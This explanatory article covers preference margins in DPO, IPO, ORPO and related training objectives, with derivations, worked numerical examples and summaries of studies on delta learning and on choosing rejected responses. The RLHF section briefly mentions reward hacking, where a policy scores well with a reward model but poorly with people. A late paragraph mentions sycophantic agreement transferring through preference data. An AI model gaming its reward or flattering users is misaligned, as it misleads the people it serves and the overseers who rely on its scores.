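# The preference margin in DPO, IPO, KTO and related training objectives, and its effect on generalisation

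## What is a preference margin?

Preference optimisation is a way of training language models on pairs of responses to the same prompt. In each pair, a person or another model has marked one response as better. That one is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. In an example from Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". Real responses are longer, averaging 234 tokens in the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for its Llama 2 chat models (*Llama 2*, 2023).

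A preference margin is roughly how strongly a model favours the chosen response over the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), identity preference optimisation (IPO) and many later objectives work by changing this margin. Interest in its size comes partly from older work on classifiers, where the margin between two classes affects performance on new data. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, appealed to that work when they added a margin term to their loss. Whether the same holds for language models depends a good deal on what one measures, and papers use "margin" for at least five different quantities.

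### From tokens to log-probabilities

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $|y|$ its length in tokens and $\pi$ the model. The model is called a policy in this literature, a term from reinforcement learning. No term in the sum is above zero, so longer responses tend to have lower totals. The totals are also very low in absolute terms. A log-probability of -50, which is normal for one exact wording of a paragraph, means about 2 chances in $10^{22}$. The difference between two log-probabilities is usually what matters. A difference of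 2 means that one response is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the log-probability of given responses and does not use rejected ones. Developers usually run SFT first and keep a frozen copy of the resulting model as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, against which they compare the model during preference training. If the user supplies no reference model, Hugging Face's trainer uses the model as it stood before DPO began.

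### The Bradley-Terry model and the implicit reward

To get from comparisons to a training signal, one needs some account of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a reward $r$, a single number for its quality, and makes the probability of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference:

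$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the probability.

The Bradley-Terry model makes an assumption about people that can fail. Suppose they pick answer P over Q 73% of the time, and Q over R 73% of the time. The reward differences add up, so the model requires them to pick P over R 88% of the time. Circular preferences break this rule, but Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that preferences with a consistent order can break it too, and that a larger network does not fix the mismatch.

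In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older procedure, developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the policy to earn a high reward without moving too far from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the policy generates, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in them. *Llama 2* also reports that the penalty was useful against reward hacking, where a policy gets high scores from the reward model but low scores from people.

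This objective has an exact solution, and the implicit reward comes out of it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start by dividing the objective by $-\beta$. The task is now to minimise the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$. Next they define the distribution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

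where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself, which is the reference policy reweighted towards high-reward responses. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

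$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same in both, cancels. The remaining term, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a model $\pi_\theta$ in training, is the implicit reward. DPO trains the model so that the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to implicit rewards, gives high probability to the recorded choices. It needs no separate reward model.

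The implicit reward preserves differences in the original reward only between responses to the same prompt, because the term that cancels within a pair varies from prompt to prompt. An implicit reward of 0.5 for a response to one prompt and 0.3 for a response to another therefore does not show that the first response is better.

### Five quantities called "margin"

The simplest definition of the margin is the log-probability gap, $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, where $y_w$ is the chosen (winning) response and $y_l$ is the rejected (losing) one. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng et al., 2024) uses "margin" in this sense. SimPO uses a variant that divides each log-probability by the response's length before taking the difference.

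Subtracting the reference policy's log-probability gap from the trained policy's gives the log-ratio gap, which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) write as $h_\pi$ in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Since the reference policy never changes, the trained policy's gap and the log-ratio gap differ by a constant on any given pair, and training changes both by the same amount. The important difference is where they equal zero. The log-ratio gap is zero when the trained and reference policies have the same log-probability gap, even if both favour one response.

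The implicit margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards, and it equals the log-ratio gap multiplied by $\beta$. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it the "reward margin", and Hugging Face's trainer logs its average as `rewards/margins`. A log-ratio gap of 17 gives an implicit margin of 1.7 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 8.5 when $\beta$ is 0.5, so margins from runs with different values of $\beta$ are not directly comparable.

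A target margin, by contrast, is a number that the designer sets in the loss, not one measured from a model. Meng and colleagues add a target margin $\gamma$, the same for every pair, to push the chosen response's reward at least $\gamma$ above the rejected response's. The *Llama 2* team had earlier used a target that was larger for pairs where annotators saw a clearer difference, but they used it to train a separate reward model, not the chat model itself.

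Preference strength is the annotators' judgement of how much better the chosen response is, and it set the target in Llama 2. Annotators rated it on a four-point scale from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". The ratings were informative, since on Meta's own helpfulness test set the helpfulness reward model picked the chosen response in 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs but in only 54.7% of the "negligibly better / unsure" pairs. Many data sets record only which response won. Such binary labels give mainly the order of the two responses, as *ResponseRank* (2025) points out, so a wide implicit margin after training is not in itself evidence that annotators strongly preferred the chosen response.

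### One pair, three models

An invented example illustrates the differences. In one preference pair, the chosen response has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 50. The reference policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of -50 and the rejected one -48. The example uses a $\beta$ of 0.1, the starting value that *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, Thinking Machines' guide for users of its training service, recommends. Models A, B and C are three possible results of training.

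| | Reference | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, chosen | -50 | -45 | -55 | -50 |
| Log-probability, rejected | -48 | -60 | -70 | -49 |
| Log-probability gap | -2 | 15 | 15 | -1 |
| Log-ratio gap | 0 | 17 | 17 | 1 |
| Implicit reward, chosen | 0 | 0.5 | -0.5 | 0 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | -1.2 | -2.2 | -0.1 |
| Implicit margin | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.1 |

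The implicit margin for model A is $0.1\times[(-45+50)-(-60+48)]=0.1\times 17=1.7$. For model B it is $0.1\times[(-55+50)-(-70+48)]$, which is also 1.7. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this margin to an 85% chance that a person prefers the chosen response. Any loss that depends only on the log-ratio gap has the same value for both models.

However, the chosen response became about 148 times as likely as under the reference policy in A, and about 148 times less likely in B. The margin in B is wide only because the rejected response's probability fell by a much larger factor. The probability that both responses lost in B went to other texts, which the margin does not track. In real training runs on a set of summaries, Yuan and colleagues saw the gap widen while both log-probabilities rose in one run and while both fell in another. A fall in the chosen response's probability while the margin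 grows is called likelihood displacement.

Both models look worse after adjusting for length. A averages -1.125 per token on the chosen response and -1.2 on the rejected one, a gap of 0.075. B's gap is 0.025. Most of the 15-point difference between the two responses comes from the rejected one being ten tokens longer.

### Two kinds of accuracy

Model C has a positive implicit margin, 0.1, but still makes the rejected response about 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one. The ratio was 7.4 under the reference policy, so training reduced the preference for the rejected response without reversing it. C therefore counts as correct on this pair if accuracy is based on the implicit margin, but not if it is based on which response the model makes more likely.

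Implicit-reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive implicit margin. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher probability, regardless of the reference policy. C counts as correct on the first measure but not the second. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) states that the policy ranks a pair correctly when the implicit margin divided by $\beta$ is at least as large as the reference policy's bias toward the rejected response. For C, the first quantity is 1 and the bias is 2, so the implicit margin would have to reach 0.2 for the two responses to be equally probable.

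Implicit-reward accuracy and ranking accuracy start at different values. Before training, the model equals the reference policy, so every implicit margin is zero and implicit-reward accuracy is one half if ties count as half. Ranking accuracy starts at whatever the reference policy scores. Hugging Face's `rewards/accuracies` measures implicit-reward accuracy. Thinking Machines describes its accuracy metric as how often the model prefers the chosen response, which could fit either measure.

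Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy the more important of the two in practice, because users receive text sampled from the model, not from its ratio to a reference. However, they do not recommend it as a measure of quality. Length also distorts it, because chosen responses are often longer, which lowers their total log-probability. In 2024 they measured open models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, and most ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common data sets. Meng and colleagues trained a model with DPO and found that the chosen response had the higher log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. Wills and colleagues (2026), who call implicit-reward accuracy "contextual preference accuracy", also warn that a positive margin does not mean the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one, and that both may have lost probability.

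### Three tests of generalisation

Testing whether a margin helps a model generalise requires data that was not used in training. In the least demanding test, researchers hold out some pairs from the data set and check how many the trained model orders correctly. The prompts are new, but the pairs come from the same kinds of users, models and judges as the training data.

Pairs from another source are harder to rank, and the way they differ from the training pairs matters. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the response. Implicit rewards were less accurate than explicit ones on paraphrased or translated test responses, but did as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code.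 In a small controlled experiment, models learned to rank a few handwritten statements of agreement above statements of disagreement. Implicit rewards ordered the original wordings perfectly but ordered paraphrases correctly only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing, while the explicit models made no mistakes on either. The team's explanation is that implicit rewards depend on particular tokens, so raising the reward of one sentence can lower that of another with the same meaning. An earlier paper, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024), reported a milder weakness, with accuracy dropping by 3% on average across five shifted settings and by 7% at worst.

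The remaining test is whether the model writes good answers to new prompts. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. AlpacaEval 2, one of the benchmarks in the SimPO paper, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare the model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers.

A model can rank responses accurately and still fail to generate correct ones. Razin and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of routes through a graph, where the chosen route was a Hamiltonian cycle (it visits every point once and returns to the start) and the rejected one was not. The model's implicit-reward accuracy on unseen graphs was 99.3%, but it never generated a Hamiltonian cycle, even for the graphs it had trained on. They also prove more generally that a model can separate all correct responses from all incorrect ones by an implicit margin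 $\delta$ while the total probability of a correct response grows by a factor of at most $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. If $\delta$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, that factor is about 2.7, so a model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of a correct response would still almost never produce one.

Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate moved together early in training, while the model was still close to its reference policy, and in opposite directions once it was far from that policy.

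## How does training on the gap differ from training on the chosen response alone?

Let $g(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the gradient of a response's log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that increases it fastest. An SFT step on the chosen response $y_w$ moves the parameters along $g(y_w)$. The simplest pairwise loss is the negative of the log-probability gap between $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, and a step on it moves the parameters along $g(y_w)-g(y_l)$. The extra term, $-g(y_l)$, pushes down the probability of the rejected response.

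DPO uses the same pairwise direction, with a weight that depends on the implicit margin $m$:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[g(y_w)-g(y_l)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 before training, when $m$ is zero, and about 0.12 once $m$ reaches 2. A pair therefore has less influence on training as its margin widens.

Two answers to one prompt usually share a topic, a format and many words, so a change that makes one of them more likely tends to make the other more likely too. After a small step of size $\eta$, the log-probability of a response changes by roughly $\eta$ times the inner product of its own gradient with the direction of the step. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the two gradients, and suppose that both have length 1 and that their inner product is 0.8, as it might be for two similar texts. The changes, in units of $\eta$, are then:

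| | SFT on the chosen response | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | $\lVert g_w\rVert^2 = 1$ | $\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l = 0.2$ |
| Rejected response | $g_w\cdot g_l = 0.8$ | $g_w\cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2 = -0.2$ |
| Log-probability gap | $\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l = 0.2$ | $\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2 = 0.4$ |

SFT makes both responses much more likely but barely separates them. The pairwise step separates them twice as fast but raises the chosen response only a fifth as much, because most of the chosen response's gradient $g_w$ and the rejected response's gradient $g_l$ cancels, leaving the part in which the responses differ. If $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, the pairwise step lowers the chosen response's probability, which is one way likelihood displacement can happen.

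### SFT can raise the rejected response too

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen responses alone can also make the rejected responses more likely. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta, on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons between chatbot answers. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rose together during training, and some rejected responses ended up more likely than the chosen ones.

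Their explanation is that the SFT loss has a term only for the tokens of the given response. Raising one token's probability lowers the total probability of the other tokens at that position, but the loss treats a token from the rejected response like any other token. The model also learns what the two responses have in common, such as how a chatbot talks.

Hong and colleagues' remedy, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), keeps the SFT loss and adds a mild penalty:

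$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right),\qquad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

Here $\log P(y)$ is the average log-probability per token, and $\lambda$ was between 0.1 and 0.25 in the main runs. The loss needs no reference policy. On the first version of AlpacaEval, Microsoft's Phi-2 model reached a win rate of 48.4% after SFT, 50.6% after SFT followed by DPO, and 71.8% with ORPO. The DPO baseline may have been weak, since the same SFT-then-DPO procedure applied to Llama 2 7B produced a model whose outputs could not be evaluated.

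### Early comparisons with DPO

In 2024 it was still unclear whether preference training needed a term that lowers the probability of rejected responses, or whether SFT on good responses was enough. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) called this downward push a "negative gradient" in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They began with a bandit problem, a simplified task in which a policy picks an action and receives a reward. Each action was a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and its reward was the average of known rewards for its tokens. The best tokens were rare under the reference policy in one version of the problem and common in the other.

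With fixed training data, IPO found better policies than methods that only raise the probability of good actions, such as best-of-N, which trains on the best of several samples. Adding a term that lowered the probability of the worse actions brought best-of-N close to IPO. Lowering these probabilities helped less when the best tokens were already common, and best-of-N beat IPO in an even simpler version of the experiment with one-token actions.

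Experiments with language models followed the same pattern. When the reward favoured the shortest possible answers, which the reference policy seldom wrote, DPO did far better than SFT on preferred responses. When it favoured answers near the average length of 203, the two methods did about equally well. The team then trained Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, two general preference data sets. In both cases, DPO improved on the reference policy by much more than SFT did, as scored by a separate reward model.

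Tajwar and colleagues also measured the log-probability gap on held-out pairs, which stayed near zero under SFT and grew under DPO. SFT raised the log-probabilities of both responses with both Pythia and Mistral, as in Hong and colleagues' experiment. DPO lowered both with Pythia, but with Mistral it raised the chosen response's and lowered the rejected one's. Tajwar and colleagues attributed this difference to Mistral's larger capacity and to UltraFeedback's pairs, in which the two responses often came from models of different ability and so had less in common.

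In their theoretical account, SFT pushes the policy to cover every good response in the data, while a negative gradient quickly moves probability to a few good responses that are already fairly likely under the policy. The models were small and old, and a reward model judged their responses. The finding that results depend on what the reference policy already does has held up better than any particular score.

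### The Delta Learning Hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from a preference pair even when the chosen response is no better than what the model can already write. Under their hypothesis, this works as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one in some informative way, even if SFT on the chosen response would make the model worse.

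One experiment used UltraFeedback with all responses removed from models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same chosen responses, paired with their rejected ones, raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

A toy experiment with bold headings gave a much larger effect. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, while pairs with equal numbers of headings left it close to the original, at 6.1. The model had learned to use more headings, but nothing in the pairs indicated how many were enough.

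The main experiment simplified the recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The original recipe collects responses to 271,000 prompts from strong models and uses GPT-4o to pick the better ones, at a cost of about $10,000 for the judging alone. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from a smaller model in the same family. These are the averages on 11 benchmarks:

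| Training data for DPO | Chosen model's own average | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | | 63.0 |

The "weak" models have some strengths that their average scores hide. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, twice Tülu-3-8B-SFT's 31.2, so some of the improvement there could be ordinary learning from a better model. Other results are harder to explain that way. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the trained model rose from 71.3 to 78.6, although Qwen 2.5 3B scored only 64.0. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote the chosen responses, the trained model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76.0 to 81.5, although Llama scored only 75.7.

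To test how the size of the gap matters, the team built 21 data sets, one for each pair of the seven Qwen 2.5 models between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The larger model always supplied the chosen response. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and the gap for each data set was the difference between its two models' average scores. Average benchmark results rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data and the Qwen 3B-over-1.5B pairs both had larger gaps than that, which may be why they worked about equally well.

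Three data sets did not fit the trend. Pairs with the 1.5B model's response chosen over the 0.5B model's helped less than their gap predicted, perhaps because the chosen responses were much worse than the model's own. Training on pairs with the 72B model's response chosen over the 32B or 14B model's left Tülu worse than before, and the log-probabilities of both responses fell during those two runs. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both responses are far better than the model's own, lowering the probability of one suppresses good behaviour, but they did not test this.

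SFT on a Qwen model's responses helped only when that model was stronger than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and it helped more the stronger the model was. DPO helped whichever Qwen model wrote the chosen responses, taking the best data set for each, and the benefit mostly stopped growing once that model was about as good as Tülu. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model beat SFT on responses from the 72B model. That comparison somewhat favours DPO, which had up to six data sets per chosen model to pick from, while SFT had one. The starting model had also already gone through SFT on strong responses, so a second round had less to add.

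Ranking responses by model size was a fairly good substitute for using a judge. It matched GPT-4o's ranking on 80.5% of the 3B-over-1.5B pairs, and relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the original 63.4. Data from the same two Qwen models also raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 from that model's own judge-ranked data.

### Why the difference between two weak models can help

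For their theoretical argument, Geng and colleagues replace the language model with a linear classifier that labels points 0 or 1. A unit vector $\theta^*$ determines the true labels, and the points have a Gaussian distribution that is the same in all directions. A classifier's accuracy then depends only on the angle between its vector and $\theta^*$. The cosine of that angle is $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the teacher that supplies chosen labels and $\alpha_r$ for a weaker teacher that supplies rejected ones.

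The two halves of the pairwise gradient cancel where the teachers agree on a label, so the student is moved only by points where they disagree, and there it moves towards the chosen teacher's label. Averaged over all points, the student moves along $v=\theta_c-\theta_r$, the difference between the teachers' vectors after scaling both to length one. The component of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, even if both are bad. SFT on the chosen teacher's labels would instead pull the student towards $\theta_c$, including that teacher's mistakes.

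The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' mistakes, and it can do harm. At the start of training, the student improves if

$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle s,e\rangle>0$$

where $s$ and $e$ are the parts of the student's vector (scaled to length one) and of $v$ that lie at right angles to $\theta^*$. The first term is the useful signal, which shrinks as the student gets better. The second is large only if the teachers' difference reinforces mistakes that the student already makes. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so for randomly drawn teachers this term is usually small. With a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

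But the improvement in that example is tiny. If the three classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, stopping at the best moment takes the student from 80% to about 80.2%. Training forever would bring it down to about 57%, below both teachers. The theorem shows that weak teachers can improve a stronger student, but a six-point improvement in Tülu needs further explanation. Real language models also learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes are unlikely to be as unrelated as the example assumes.

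### What makes a useful rejected response?

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* varied both sides of the pair. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) held the chosen side fixed in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, so their experiment tests more cleanly what the push-down term adds. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, first with SFT on GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 programming problems and then with DPO on another 24,248. The chosen response was always a GPT-4o solution that passed the tests, and the rejected one always failed at least one test. As a control, they ran further SFT on the same chosen responses. The table gives the percentage of sampled solutions that were correct on 5,000 new problems.

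| Student | After first SFT | Further SFT | DPO, rejects from the student | DPO, best smaller model's rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 67.5 |

DPO did worse than plain SFT for the three smaller students when the rejected responses were the student's own failures, but better than SFT at every student size when they were failures from smaller models. Rejects from every smaller Qwen model tested gave better results than the student's own. Generating them took between 0.9% and about half of the computation that a generator as large as the student needs. The advantage is less clear when each model gives only its most likely solution. In that setting, the 72B student got 68.3% correct with rejects from the original 72B model, and between 68.1% and 68.6% with rejects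 from smaller models.

Cai and colleagues tested whether any text would work as a rejected response. Gibberish of the same length gave almost the same results as further SFT, except for a gain of about one point at 7B. Yet DPO lowered the probability of gibberish more than that of any other rejected text, so a margin that was easy to widen brought little benefit. Real failed programs helped even when the team paired them with the wrong problems. With their tokens shuffled, those programs still kept between 40% and 93% of their advantage over gibberish. Part of what the student learns from a rejected program is therefore unrelated to its specific bug.

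They argue that the student's own failures are weak rejected responses because they are near misses, which are already likely under the reference policy and share most of their features with correct solutions. Suppose a problem requires `max(xs)`. The wrong answer `min(xs)` returns the minimum instead of the maximum. The wrong answer `max(0, max(xs))` contains the correct expression and adds an unnecessary lower limit, so pushing its probability down also pushes against the correct expression. In the gradient table above, this is the case where $g_w\cdot g_l$ is large.

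To test this, the team drew eight candidates per problem from the same generator and picked rejected responses with either low or high probability under the reference policy, matching them for length and share of tests passed. With the 1.5B generator, the 14B student scored 63.1% correct when trained with low-probability rejected responses and 61.9% with high-probability ones. Low-probability rejected responses also gave better results than randomly picked ones for all five generators.

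### Use in open training recipes

Pairs from a larger and a smaller model need no judging, and they soon became part of the training recipe for Olmo 3, a major family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (*Olmo 3*, 2025). *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olmo 3's developers found that these pairs complemented judge-ranked data.

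Curci and colleagues' own results are much less favourable to using one pair of models alone. They took the prompts from a judge-ranked data set made for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and generated new responses with pairs of models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. Training on the original data raised the OLMo 2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the single-pair data sets lowered it by an average of 0.1 points. Judge-ranked data also raised the average scores of all six other models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B made three of those models worse and made little difference to the other three.

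They blame habits that distinguish the two generators but have nothing to do with quality. Suppose that the larger model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$. Someone who looked only at that feature could then identify the chosen response with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c-p_r\rvert$$

With shares of 90% and 30%, that is 80%. Adding more prompts does not help, because the same two models produce responses with the same habits each time. In the Qwen3 4B and 0.6B pairs, the chosen response was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the judge-ranked data. Models trained on single-pair data had about 27% higher implicit-reward accuracy in training and wider margins, but worse benchmark results.

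Drawing the responses from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, improved the average for three of four trained models, but the results stayed well below those from judge-ranked data. The contrast with Geng and colleagues' success on OLMo-2-7B-SFT remains unexplained. The later study used different generators and mostly smaller students, and either difference could matter.

Training on such data can also transfer habits other than formatting. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) concerns the tendency to agree with users. Its experiments include Tülu-3-8B-SFT trained on Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a public data set which the paper classes as delta-learning data.

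### Does the gap matter, or the chosen response?

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that the quality of the chosen response mattered most and that the gap mattered little. This seems to contradict *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, although both papers started from the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Pan, Cai and colleagues used a reward model to score several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then assembled pairs with different scores and gaps. Before training on these pairs, Tülu-3-8B-SFT scored 12.7 on the version of AlpacaEval 2 that corrects for length and 76.8 on GSM8K.

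| Pairs | Chosen response's score | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: better chosen, large gap | -2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 81.2 |
| B: same chosen as A, smaller gap | -2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 81.3 |
| C: better chosen, small gap | -3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 80.8 |
| D: same chosen as C, larger gap | -3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 80.5 |
| E: worse chosen, large gap | -5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 80.5 |
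| F: worse chosen, small gap | -6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 78.0 |

A and E have nearly the same gap, but A, which has better chosen responses, scores 8.7 points higher on AlpacaEval 2. A and B differ only in their rejected responses, and the one with the wider gap scores 1.4 points higher. Between C and D, the wider gap adds 0.8 points.

Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

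$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the optimal trained policy is exactly $\pi_w$, the distribution of the chosen responses. The paper takes this as a sign that the chosen responses limit how good the trained model can become.

But the formula sets no such limit in general. Suppose that each answer is either right or wrong, and that the reference policy is right 70% of the time, the chosen responses 60% and the rejected ones 50%. SFT on the chosen responses would pull the model towards 60%. The DPO formula multiplies the reference policy's odds of being right by $1.5^{1/\beta}$, which gives 78% for $\beta=1$ and 99% for $\beta=0.1$. This is a simple example of delta learning. The same multiplication applies to bullet points or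 length if those differ between the chosen and rejected responses, which is Curci and colleagues' complaint. Actual training, with limited data and time, may not get close to the ideal policy.

Several differences in setup could reconcile the two sets of results:

- Pan and colleagues' smallest gaps may already be past the point where Geng and colleagues saw the benefit level off. One team used a reward model's scores and the other GPT-4o's ratings, so the numbers do not convert. Pan and colleagues agree that pairs with almost no contrast give DPO little to learn from.
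- The effect of chosen quality is largest on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares whole answers. Between A and E it is only 0.7 points on GSM8K. Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning or code.
- Pan and colleagues selected individual responses by reward-model score, and a reward model may like the same things as AlpacaEval's judge. In Geng and colleagues' data, quality depended on which model wrote the response.

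Pan and colleagues' results with weaker pairs also support part of the delta hypothesis. Training on UltraFeedback pairs with chosen responses from the second-lowest of five quality levels and rejected responses from the lowest still raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 25.8. Similarly weak pairs from Open Assistant 2, a smaller data set, raised it to 15.2 but lowered the IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5.

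### When SFT is enough

Pan and colleagues found that DPO nearly turns into SFT when the chosen responses stay fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model in training. For any model, the average of $g(y)$ over its own samples is zero because its probabilities always add up to one. While the weight $\sigma(-m)$ is close to one half for every pair, the updates that lower the probabilities of rejected responses therefore cancel on average. This leaves SFT on the chosen responses plus a small KL penalty. In an experiment with the best UltraFeedback responses, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and SFT scored 35.8.

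The cancellation fails if one keeps only the incorrect samples or stops refreshing them. Cai and colleagues did both when they used the student's own failures, so their poor results do not contradict the theorem.

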